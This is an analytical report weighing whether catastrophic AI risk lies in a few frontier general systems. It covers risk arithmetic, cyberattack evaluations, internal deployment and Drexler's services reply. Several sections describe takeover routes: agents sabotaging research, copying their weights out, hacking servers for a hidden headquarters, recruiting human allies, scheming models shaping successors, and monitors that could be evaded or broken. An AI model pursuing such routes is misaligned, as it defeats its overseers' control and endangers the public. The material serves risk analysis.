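# The argument that catastrophic AI risk concentrates in a few frontier general systems

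## What the argument says and what its terms mean

Most machine-learning models do one job, such as filtering spam or planning delivery routes. A large bank, for example, might run eight hundred of them to flag odd card payments, estimate whether borrowers will default, and forecast how much cash each branch needs. When the fraud model fails, the bank loses money and irritates its customers. None of the eight hundred models could write original malware, and adding thousands more like them would not give the bank one that could.

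A single model at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can be compared with the bank. Anthropic calls it Model 2. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's best model, and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. Anthropic's own risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and Anthropic kept it for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a wider gap in November. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and reported that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than any they had made public. The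 sources are anonymous and some are employees who distrust their own executives, so "far" may overstate the gap.

The concentration argument is the claim that catastrophic AI risk depends on a few frontier general systems and not on how many narrow models are in use. On this view, comparing the bank's eight hundred models with Anthropic's one is the wrong way to measure that risk.

### The terms

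A narrow model is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as fraud detection or protein design. A general system can do a wide range of tasks, and is usually built around a large language model, a network trained on enormous quantities of text. A frontier system is a general system at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, whether or not its developer has released it.

This report distinguishes between models and systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) bases the distinction on weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The weights are part of the model, while the operator's standing instructions and any database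 the model can consult are part of the system. The same model can therefore be harmless in a chat window and much less safe in a system that gives it a command line and a password.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a developer with enough hardware can run thousands at once. Internal deployment means making a system available for use only inside the organisation that developed it. This is ordinary practice. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, generating training data and evaluating other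 models among the ways developers use internal models.

Catastrophic harm here means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or seizure of a state. Other writers define it differently, and the definition affects how easy the concentration argument is to defend. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks over several rounds, and counted as catastrophic, among other things, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Faulty credit models at many banks might conceivably cause a loss that large too, but it is hard to see how they would kill a million people, so a low financial threshold makes the argument harder to defend. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes catastrophic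 risks as consisting mainly of loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. That definition excludes a bank's credit models, which makes the argument easier to defend.

### The four premises

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Catastrophic harm needs capability above some level.
2. Only frontier general systems reach that level.
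3. One such system is enough to cause the harm.
4. It can do so without its developer ever releasing it.

If all four hold, catastrophic risk depends on the few frontier general systems, not on how many narrow models exist.

The need for capability is easy to accept for deliberate harm, since designing a pathogen takes skill that eight hundred credit models together would not have. It is less obvious for accidents, because many mediocre systems could fail in the same way at the same time. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures across high-stakes uses as one way a general-purpose model could lead to catastrophe. Such failures require a model that many institutions depend on, but it need not be highly capable.

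The claim that only frontier general systems reach the level depends on where the border between narrow and general lies, and sources draw it differently. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to several tasks. By the definitions above it is narrow. The World Internet Conference goes further and counts any model at the limit of capability in a specialised domain as "frontier". If a biological design tool turned out to be dangerous, a defender of the argument could reply that the tool was general, or frontier, all along, and the premise would then be true whatever happened. The premise is worth testing only if systems are sorted into narrow and general before anyone looks at how dangerous they are.

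The argument gets its force from the premise that one system is enough to cause a catastrophe. This is a claim about what could happen, with no estimate of how likely it is. Developers accept at least the spirit of another premise, that a model can cause harm without being released. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in Mills's report. But the remark concerns the company's responsibilities and does not concede that an internal model could cause a disaster. The first reason to think one could is the access it may have. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), an internal system may call other AI systems, change the code they depend on and launch training runs.

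### What counts as one system

The claim that "one such system is enough" is hard to interpret because it is unclear what counts as one system. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a scenario set in 2030 in which a householder accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and at some point a piece of software joins a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether the agent and its copies are one actor or eighteen. Writing about legal liability, Arbel and colleagues conclude that goals do not reliably attach to a model, an instance or a thread, so a court cannot use any of these as the unit for counting actors.

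The term "thread" comes from a taxonomy by the philosopher David Chalmers, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out. A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model over some period. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever the hardware. A thread is a chain of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before, as when a service switches a user from a quick model to a slower one halfway through. Chalmers asks which of these could be an individual with a mind. The concentration argument concerns what would have to act for the harm to occur, and for that purpose "one system" has four useful senses: one set of weights, one instance, a coordinated group of instances, or one developer.

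The premises do not all use "system" in the same sense. The premise that only frontier general systems reach the dangerous level is about sets of weights and the tools attached to them, since those are what developers test and rank. The premise that one system is enough is hard to believe if it means a single instance, which is fast but follows only one train of thought. It is much easier to believe if it means several thousand instances that share a goal and divide the labour. The premise about release concerns developers, who decide whether to release a model and may hold several at once. Anthropic's August report, for example, covered both a Model 1 and a Model 2.

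The argument is open to the charge that it changes the meaning of "system" partway through, which would make it invalid. Showing that a set of weights does well on a test of hacking skill does not show that one running copy could bring down a power grid. The premises fit together if "system" means one set of weights that one developer runs as a coordinated group of instances. This reading narrows the claim, because the number of instances and the hardware they run on then matter a great deal. The argument treats the number of narrow models as unimportant, but that does not justify ignoring the number of copies of a frontier model.

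The repaired version also covers only models whose weights stay with their developer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. There is still one set of weights, but an unknown number of operators run separate groups of instances for their own aims. Whether risk then sits in "a few systems" depends on whether "system" means a set of weights or a group of instances.

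### Two readings of the conclusion

People who make the argument may mean either of two things. The weaker claim is that a large number of narrow models is no evidence that catastrophic risk is low. The stronger claim is that the number of narrow models has no effect on catastrophic risk.

The weaker reading requires little support. A person who inspects the bank's eight hundred models and finds them all harmless has learned about credit scoring but not about Model 2. The inspection also gives no evidence that the risk is high. The stronger reading requires much more support. It assumes that only frontier general systems reach the dangerous level, that narrow models do not combine into something dangerous, and that they do not affect what frontier systems can do.

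Similarly, even strong evidence that a single frontier system could cause a disaster doesn't show that nothing else could, just as evidence that a dropped match can burn down a house doesn't show that bad wiring can't.

Several official and expert assessments leave open whether catastrophic AI risk comes only from a few frontier systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) links systemic risks to the widespread deployment of AI models and "not exclusively model-level capabilities". Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" in nearly the same way and give disruption to labour markets as an example, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave five risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, even with pragmatic safeguards in place. These included dangerous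 capabilities and weapons, but also environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, which no single agent in a data centre would bring about.

These systemic risks count against the premise that harm requires one system above some level of capability, which is a problem for the stronger reading. But they come mostly from general-purpose models in very wide use, so they give little reason to think that narrow models such as the bank's fraud detector are more dangerous, or that the number of narrow models matters.

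### The arithmetic

To illustrate the dispute with invented numbers, suppose that a million narrow models are in use, each with a one-in-a-trillion (10^-12) chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, along with three frontier systems, each with a one-in-a-thousand (10^-3) chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* systems causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each system's chance. When *np* is small, this is very nearly *np*.

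| Illustrative case | Systems | Yearly chance each | Yearly chance together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow models, low figure | 1,000,000 | 10^-12 | about 10^-6 |
| Narrow models, higher figure | 1,000,000 | 10^-9 | about 10^-3 |
| Frontier systems | 3 | 10^-3 | about 3 × 10^-3 |

With the low figure, the three frontier systems carry three thousand times the risk of the million narrow ones, and it would take three billion narrow models to match them. The average risk over all 1,000,003 systems is about three in a billion, which sounds reassuring even though the total yearly risk is three in a thousand. This example illustrates the weaker reading. The stronger reading is, strictly speaking, false even here, since each new narrow model adds some risk, though its defenders can fairly answer that the addition is too small to matter.

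At the higher figure, one in a billion each, the narrow models together carry a third as much risk as the frontier systems, so their number matters. The conclusion therefore depends on the probabilities, which the history of narrow models cannot settle. A million models running for ten years make ten million model-years. The expected number of catastrophes over that time is 0.01 at one in a billion and 0.00001 at one in a trillion, so a decade without a catastrophe is likely in either case.

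The average also does not show how the risk is spread across models. If one of a million models carries a risk of 10^-3 and the rest carry none, the average is exactly 10^-9. A single exceptional specialised model could therefore produce the higher figure, even if ordinary systems such as spam filters carry no risk. Biological design tools are the usual candidates.

The frontier row also rests on little beyond judgement. Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", words that could cover several orders of magnitude. The panel of Saeri and colleagues put the chance that AI with dangerous capabilities causes catastrophic harm over five years at 21.5% if no one adds further safeguards. Spread evenly, that is nearly 5% a year, some sixteen times the illustrative total for the three frontier systems. But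 the panel counted the $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, and its category did not separate frontier systems from narrow ones. Saeri and colleagues also describe such figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

Another assumption is that the systems do not affect one another. If three frontier systems share a flaw because their developers trained them in similar ways, their disasters will tend to coincide, and the sum will somewhat overstate the chance that at least one occurs. That error is small, since the true figure still lies between one and three in a thousand. The error is worse when harm comes from a combination of systems, as when trading models at many banks all sell at once. No single model causes such a crash, so adding up the models' individual probabilities will miss it, however careful the estimates are.

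Stix and colleagues left small systems out of their study of internal deployment because the "limited capabilities and narrow applicability" of such systems make severe risks from their internal use less likely in most cases. This claim about likelihood is much more modest than the stronger reading. They allow a small number of exceptions and name one, the control monitor, which is a model used to detect dangerous behaviour in a more capable model.

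A monitor has almost no power to do harm by itself, so it would get a probability near zero if it were entered in the table as a narrow model. But suppose it stops nine out of ten dangerous actions by the frontier system it watches, and the frontier system's probability of one in a thousand already takes this into account. If the monitor breaks, that probability rises to about one in a hundred. The monitor changes the frontier row by multiplying its probability, so a sum that treats the two rows separately can't include this effect.

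## The case that one frontier system could be enough

People who make the concentration argument often start from the possibility that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder dominate the whole world. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the holder might also need to be safe from every later attack.

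The advantage an AI system would need depends on the type of catastrophe. A system that helped release a pathogen and then went permanently offline in the chaos would have caused mass death without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. Seizing one state would require an advantage over that state alone. Only a lasting loss of human control would require something close to the advantage Bostrom described, so showing that no AI system could conquer the world doesn't refute the whole claim.

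Bostrom expected the advantage to come from abilities far beyond the human level. Holden Karnofsky summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes: designing better AI, hacking software across the world, manipulating people, making money fast, out-planning every opponent and inventing weapons. Karnofsky thinks the danger would remain even if AI systems only ever matched a skilled person working remotely from a computer. They could still come to outnumber humanity and have more resources. If they coordinated against humanity, he argues, the outcome would depend on "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

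Karnofsky set aside why AI systems would attack anyone and asked only whether an attack could succeed, so his essay gives no probability. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The case depends on how capable one copy of a system is and how many copies its developer can run, and both are easier to check in 2026 than they were when Bostrom and Karnofsky wrote.

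### What frontier models can do

Hacking is a good place to check the first point, because the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on it. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it called "The Last Ones", in which the attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attacker must scout the network, exploit a flaw, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, take unfamiliar software apart to see how it works, and secure its access for later. UK AISI estimates that the whole attack would take people about 20 hours.

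The model works as an agent that reasons about what to do, runs a command, reads the result and repeats, using a standard set of hacking tools. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and a run earns credit for each one it reaches. The evaluators gave each model five independent runs and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They compressed the model's older notes so that long runs could continue.

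Older models stall early in this test. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, GPT-4o's curve flattens, while the curves for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply after the first million tokens. If a model keeps getting further as its operator spends more on running it, whoever has the most hardware gets the most capability out of the same weights.

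By May 2026, UK AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also solved a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. UK AISI had earlier measured a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level puzzles that each test a single hacking skill. No model could complete such puzzles before April 2025.

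With only ten attempts, six successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true success rate. Even the low end would worry a defender, because an attacker with many copies of the system can try many times. At a 26% success rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. Attempts on a real network are not independent, though, since a failed one may alert the people who run it.

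Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability* quotes UK AISI as saying that, in these tests, it explicitly directed the model to attack, gave it network access and pointed it at vulnerable networks. The tests therefore show what the model can do on instruction. They provide little evidence about whether it would attack unprompted, and less about how it would perform against a well-defended target. Criminals also already break into corporate networks without causing a global catastrophe. But the tests show that an operator can now get about twenty hours of an expert's work without the expert, and can do so repeatedly.

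In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in the Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version of those rules reserved "Critical" for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. That is a far stronger claim than success on a vulnerable test network, but it is OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI began rolling Astra out two days later, though Axios reported that it would limit the full cyber tools to a small group of testers. The designation supports the premise that frontier systems reach dangerous levels of capability, but Astra is a poor example of a system that its developer never releases.

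### How many copies one developer can run

Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. When training ends, the developer still has the chips and can use them to run many copies.

Karnofsky quantified this using a framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations, and that one copy would need 10^14 operations per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, which he rounded to 300 million. Equivalently, the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky noted that this would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the size of the US armed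 forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

No such system exists in 2026, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the figures needed to repeat the calculation for its best model, so a modern version has to use assumptions. This one assumes that training took 10^27 operations, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. A leading data-centre chip performs on the order of 10^15 operations per second. Each copy would use about 10^13 operations per second if a hundred copies shared a chip, or 10^15 if it needed a whole chip.

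| Case | Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's 2022 estimate | 10^30 | 10^14 | about 317 million |
| Illustrative 2026 model, 100 copies to a chip | 10^27 | 10^13 | about 3.2 million |
| Illustrative 2026 model, one copy to a chip | 10^27 | 10^15 | about 32,000 |

The answer falls by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Three million copies would be roughly the size of the US armed forces, and thirty-two thousand would be the size of a large company. The table spreads the work over a year, so if the training run lasted three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once. That is still a lot of workers for one organisation, but it doesn't rival the population of the world, and that comparison is most of what makes Karnofsky's version persuasive.

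In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This observed figure is close to the table's bottom row only by coincidence. That row is an upper limit for an imagined training budget, while Anthropic's figure is better read as a minimum, because it counts only the agents its staff were using on one platform and leaves out any hardware that was serving customers or training new models.

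Thirty thousand agents working round the clock put in about 263 million hours a year, as many as 131,000 people in full-time jobs. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, though. Raj, in *AI is now building AI* (2026), notes that Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any area of research that Anthropic measured. The figure also doesn't show that the agents form one system in the sense the argument needs, which is a coordinated group that a developer runs on one set of weights. They may run on several versions of Claude, and they do many different jobs for many people. Karnofsky assumes coordination from the outset. He suggests in a footnote that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other. That is a plausible way for them to communicate, but it does not explain why they would agree on anything.

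The safeguards on the 30,000 agents are mostly other software. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and Raj reports that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions, some of them no doubt false alarms. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. If the monitors miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, staff are unlikely to come across it by chance.

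Karnofsky also expected the number of copies to grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware or find ways to run more cheaply. Renting is harder in the 2026 market than he supposed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and a piece titled "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)". The copies would have to outbid paying customers for chips, and most of the world's AI chips would initially be in use elsewhere.

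### Routes from internal use to disaster

Most industries test products for safety just before selling them, because the danger is to the customer. Carmakers crash-test cars, and toymakers check for parts a child might swallow. In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that "Powerful AI systems are not ordinary products", since a developer can endanger the public by merely possessing one or using it in-house. METR compared developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to secure them long before any deployment. The comparison is fair with respect to the duty of care, but stolen model weights cannot spread unaided as a leaked pathogen can, so each route to harm that METR describes needs further steps before anyone dies.

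Theft supports the premise that a system can do harm without its developer releasing it. METR observes that a company can stop its customers from misusing a model by closing public access, and can stop its staff by no longer using it, but that the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. Once someone steals them, the developer no longer decides who runs the system, as with an open-weight model. The thief must still remove whatever refusals the developer trained into the model, must want to cause mass harm and not just get money or industrial secrets, and must find hardware. Running thousands of copies takes as many chips for a thief as for the developer. A hostile state has enough chips but a terrorist cell does not, although Stix and colleagues mention that an attacker could break in and run hidden jobs on the developer's own machines.

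An employee could misuse a frontier model without stealing it. Developers keep research versions of their models that comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues call these helpful-only models and point out that the public never gets them. METR worries that staff might misuse a model "for ideological or practical reasons". Whether that ends in catastrophe depends on how much the model adds to what the employee could have done with textbooks and a few skilled friends, and on how much of the plan is physical, since a model can explain how to grow a virus but a person still has to grow it. The risk from insiders therefore depends on the premise that only frontier general systems reach the dangerous level. If a much weaker tool would work just as well for the employee, guarding the best model makes little difference.

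A system that goes wrong could cause a catastrophe without the help of thieves or rogue employees. METR describes agents that pursue goals nobody intended by sabotaging AI research, copying their own weights off the company's hardware, or winning human supporters through persuasion or coercion. It says this could happen during training, before anyone uses the model. For a catastrophe, enough instances would have to act on the same goal, the monitors would have to miss it, and the agents would have to find computers outside the company and keep them after people started looking. The July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents, is some evidence that agents can get out, but not that they could stay out and then cause mass death.

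In an appendix, Karnofsky tries to fill in those later steps. Hostile AI systems would need a "headquarters", meaning property and servers that people could not easily switch off. They might get one by recruiting human allies to rent it, or by hacking their own company's servers so that they appeared to be doing their jobs. From there they could make money, design weapons and infiltrate other systems. But in the version he regards as the default, people have already spread AI throughout the economy, perhaps with control of robots and military drones, and the systems mostly behave well until they see a chance to act together. This scenario depends on wide release and on many systems taking part, including the ones people would turn to for help.

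Karnofsky's other version fits the concentration argument better. In it, people restrict human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, and a single system hacks enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some allies, earns money and buys more capacity. He calls this situation "in many ways even more dangerous", because the first system to escape would have little competition for server space. This version depends almost entirely on the premise that one system is enough, and the premise has to hold for a system that begins with a handful of copies and must multiply in secret.

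A system that corrupts later models need not be able to cause a catastrophe itself. It only has to influence a model that will be able to, which considerably relaxes the premise about capability. Stix and colleagues think that internal systems may come to have permission to read, write and run code on their own training pipelines or those of their successors. A scheming system, one that covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to work normally, could use that access to shape the next model. An employee could also do so by subtly altering training data or evaluation metrics so that a hidden loyalty passes from one generation to the next. But the planted behaviour would have to survive retraining, escape the tests on each new model and still produce coherent action years later, each of which is hard to arrange on purpose.

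The last route requires no malfunction. METR warns that developing highly capable models might give companies immense power. In their summary, Stix and colleagues describe a company that automates its research in secret and comes to rival sovereign states without their checks and balances, and a small group inside it that uses the AI to carry out a coup. Seizing a state counts as catastrophic harm by the definition used here. But analysis and strategy aren't enough to take control of ministries and troops. The plotters would also need officials and soldiers who obey them, or machines that can replace those people, and a government that notices nothing until late. This route comes closest to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage and has the same requirements. It depends on secrecy more than the others do, because a government that knew about the advantage could act against it early.

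### Why the strongest system may stay internal

All these routes matter more if developers keep their best systems to themselves for long periods. Stix and colleagues gave two commercial reasons to expect this. First, a model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product. A company that went from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions would speed up its own progress, and licence fees might be small compared with the value of that progress. Second, selling the model would let rivals use it. In a market where the first company to reach human-level AI might take nearly everything, a developer has reason to hold back until it has won. The company Safe Superintelligence has said that its first and only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that nobody outside will ever use the models it builds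 on the way.

Outsiders who see neither a company's methods nor its unreleased models will misjudge where the frontier is. When METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic redacted much of the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He was talking about what drives the company's research, not about withholding models. On unreleased models, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who holds that the recent acceleration in AI progress shows up only when they are counted.

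Costs can give a company reasons both to withhold a model and to release it. When chips are scarce, serving customers leaves fewer of them for research, so a company with an expensive model may prefer to use it only internally. Yet Stix and colleagues also cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and a few cents per query to run, and a company wants to sell a product with costs like these to as many people as possible. If low running costs show that a developer could run a very large number of copies, they are also a reason for it to release the model.

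Developers may also withhold a system for safety reasons. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could start work before others had comparable tools. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* mentions the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software among those with access. This is a good reason to withhold a model, but it means that the more dangerous a developer believes a system to be, the more likely the system is to exist only inside the company. According to Stix and colleagues, the incentives to invest in safeguards are weaker there than for a public product.

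The historical record supports delayed release better than permanent secrecy. An Anthropic employee has said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. In both cases the public got the technology, or something similar, within about a year and a half. A delay of that length may be enough for the concentration argument, because a catastrophe could happen during a single delay. It is not enough if the argument depends on some systems being used only inside the company for their whole service lives, as Stix and colleagues expect may happen.

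### From capability to catastrophe

The weakest step in the argument is from a very capable system to a catastrophe, because people would resist. A model that can take over a vulnerable test network would still have to get past people who notice, unplug servers, patch software, arrest accomplices and call in the army. Karnofsky accepts that shutting down servers would hinder hostile AI systems but doubts that it would stop a large population of them. He also expects some warning signs, and compares the situation with civil wars, where people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. But most revolts fail, so the comparison also gives a reason to doubt his view.

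In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, readers considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars that wants to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase in its productivity would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. That would be ten trillion dollars, when the world produced nearly eighty trillion a year. A 1,000-fold increase, to one trillion, would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Developers now have much bigger budgets, so they would need a smaller increase. But a company that spends $50 billion a year would still need a large one, 200-fold, to reach ten trillion.

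Another commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce everybody. It might need to dominate only a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal what others make. Christiano answered that theft works only for those who are better at it than the rest of the world, and that AI looks better suited to productive work than to war. He thought states were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to rob the world without serious consequences. A developer that keeps its best system internal could also face confiscation, since its offices, staff, bank accounts and data centres are at known addresses under some government's jurisdiction.

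Commenters who took Bostrom's side pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that disease was a major cause of the conquests and that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI system could find local allies too, and that a takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advising one side ends up in charge. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim, because the frontier system then needs a world already prepared to divide, and much of the force comes from people.

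The Manhattan Project also came up, because a country that used the first atom bombs without restraint might have dominated the world. Grace thought this plausible for the United States, but noted that it would have been hard for any small group involved. The same goes for an AI developer. Its system may give a state an overwhelming advantage without giving the company one, in which case the people who run the system would have to take control of the state first.

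The world's capacity to hit back is a good reason to doubt that one AI system could end up in permanent control, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could cause mass death, because an attacker does not have to survive to do that. One reader remarked that a government facing even odds of world domination or ruin would probably not gamble, whereas an AI system without that aversion to risk might. If so, a system could try to take control and fail, and a failed attempt that used a pathogen or attacked power grids could still kill very large numbers of people.

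Christiano made one exception to his scepticism. If the value of some resource, such as AI research capacity, changed abruptly, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% of them after the revaluation. He thought this "not too likely", and that clearer communication would make it less likely still. He thought a slow change would not matter much because others would see it coming and adjust. A fast change that surprised the world could produce the advantage Bostrom described, and a company that kept its best system to itself would have the best chance of causing such a surprise.

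## The reply that advanced AI will be a collection of services

Bostrom imagined the most capable AI as a single agent with broad abilities and goals of its own. Eric Drexler, his colleague at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought AI was unlikely to develop this way. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that AI could come to do everything people can do, and do it better, as a growing collection of services with no single agent in charge. He calls this prospect Comprehensive AI Services.

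Drexler gives two separate arguments against the fear of one all-powerful agent. The first is that a unified agent would do little that a collection of services couldn't, so people would have little reason to build it. The second is that if someone built a hostile agent anyway, it would face defensive services as capable as itself. The second argument could hold even if people build unified agents in large numbers, which matters because progress in AI since 2019 has weakened the first argument much more than the second.

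Neither argument depends on how many narrow models are in use. The bank's eight hundred models would not help against a hostile frontier system, because a model that flags odd card payments can't find the flaw in a power company's software before an attacker does. The defensive services Drexler has in mind would be roughly as capable as the attacker, so people who point to the many harmless models in the world can't claim his support.

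### General ability without a general agent

An AI service, in Drexler's sense, delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. His main example is translation. Translating a chemistry textbook well requires a lot of chemistry knowledge, and a superhuman translator might contain more knowledge about the world than any person has. But its job ends when the text is finished. Collecting money or computers for later would not help it do that job, and training that rewards fast, accurate translation does not push it to collect them.

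Developing a new service is also a series of tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, lists them in his 2019 summary of the report, which is also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Researchers pick a problem, decide what range of possible systems to search, define a measure of success, and run an optimisation method to find a system that scores well. By 2017, machine-learning systems had already automated parts of this process by finding improved network designs and training rules, but people still had to decide what range of options those systems would search.

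Drexler argues that if AI will eventually automate every human task, it will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption, but the assumption is reasonable here because Drexler is asking what advanced AI would look like if it came. On this account, better research tools can speed up the development of the next tools without any one system rewriting its own code. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes the reviewer Peter McCluskey, who compared this to Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. Drexler had proposed factories in place of nanobots that copy themselves, and now he was taking the "self-" out of recursive self-improvement.

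A collection of services becomes general when one of them develops new services. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a surface and each service as a tile that covers part of it. The matching service handles any request that lands on a tile. If a request lands in a gap, a slower service trains a new model, and if that fails, a still slower one researches a new design. To the user, the collection would seem able to do anything, though unusual requests would take longer.

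Existing techniques make this matching plausible. Neural networks can represent both requests and services as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar items, and a program can then look for the nearest match. Online shops were already matching customers with products this way in 2019. Drexler cites an algorithm that could find the hundred nearest matches among more than ten million items in about a millisecond on one processor.

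Drexler argues that the whole collection need not amount to one very powerful agent, because systems made of agents differ in structure from a single agent and their members can compete with and criticise one another. A market full of shrewd traders, for example, has no plan of its own. But he accepts that closely linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he says the conditions for avoiding this need further study.

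### The argument that unified agents add little

Drexler argues that people want AI to do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single job of this kind needs every possible skill. Meeting new demands does require a general ability to produce new skills, but that ability can be part of the development process rather than the product. A translation service, for example, doesn't need to be able to do AI research. He expects curiosity and old ambitions to keep some people interested in building humanlike agents, but he thinks military and economic competition do not in themselves require such agents.

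He also argues that, in the scenario that worries Bostrom, where an AI system improves itself until it can take over the world, the system would first have to become good at developing AI. Its developers could use that ability openly to build services step by step, with tests along the way. They would not have to let the process run hidden inside an agent and wait for the result.

Drexler also argues from specialisation. He observes that merging the daily work of organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations would bring little benefit, and that companies divide such work among specialists for good reasons. He finds the same tendency inside neural networks. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks started out alike but came to specialise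 in different aspects of meaning and grammar during training, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

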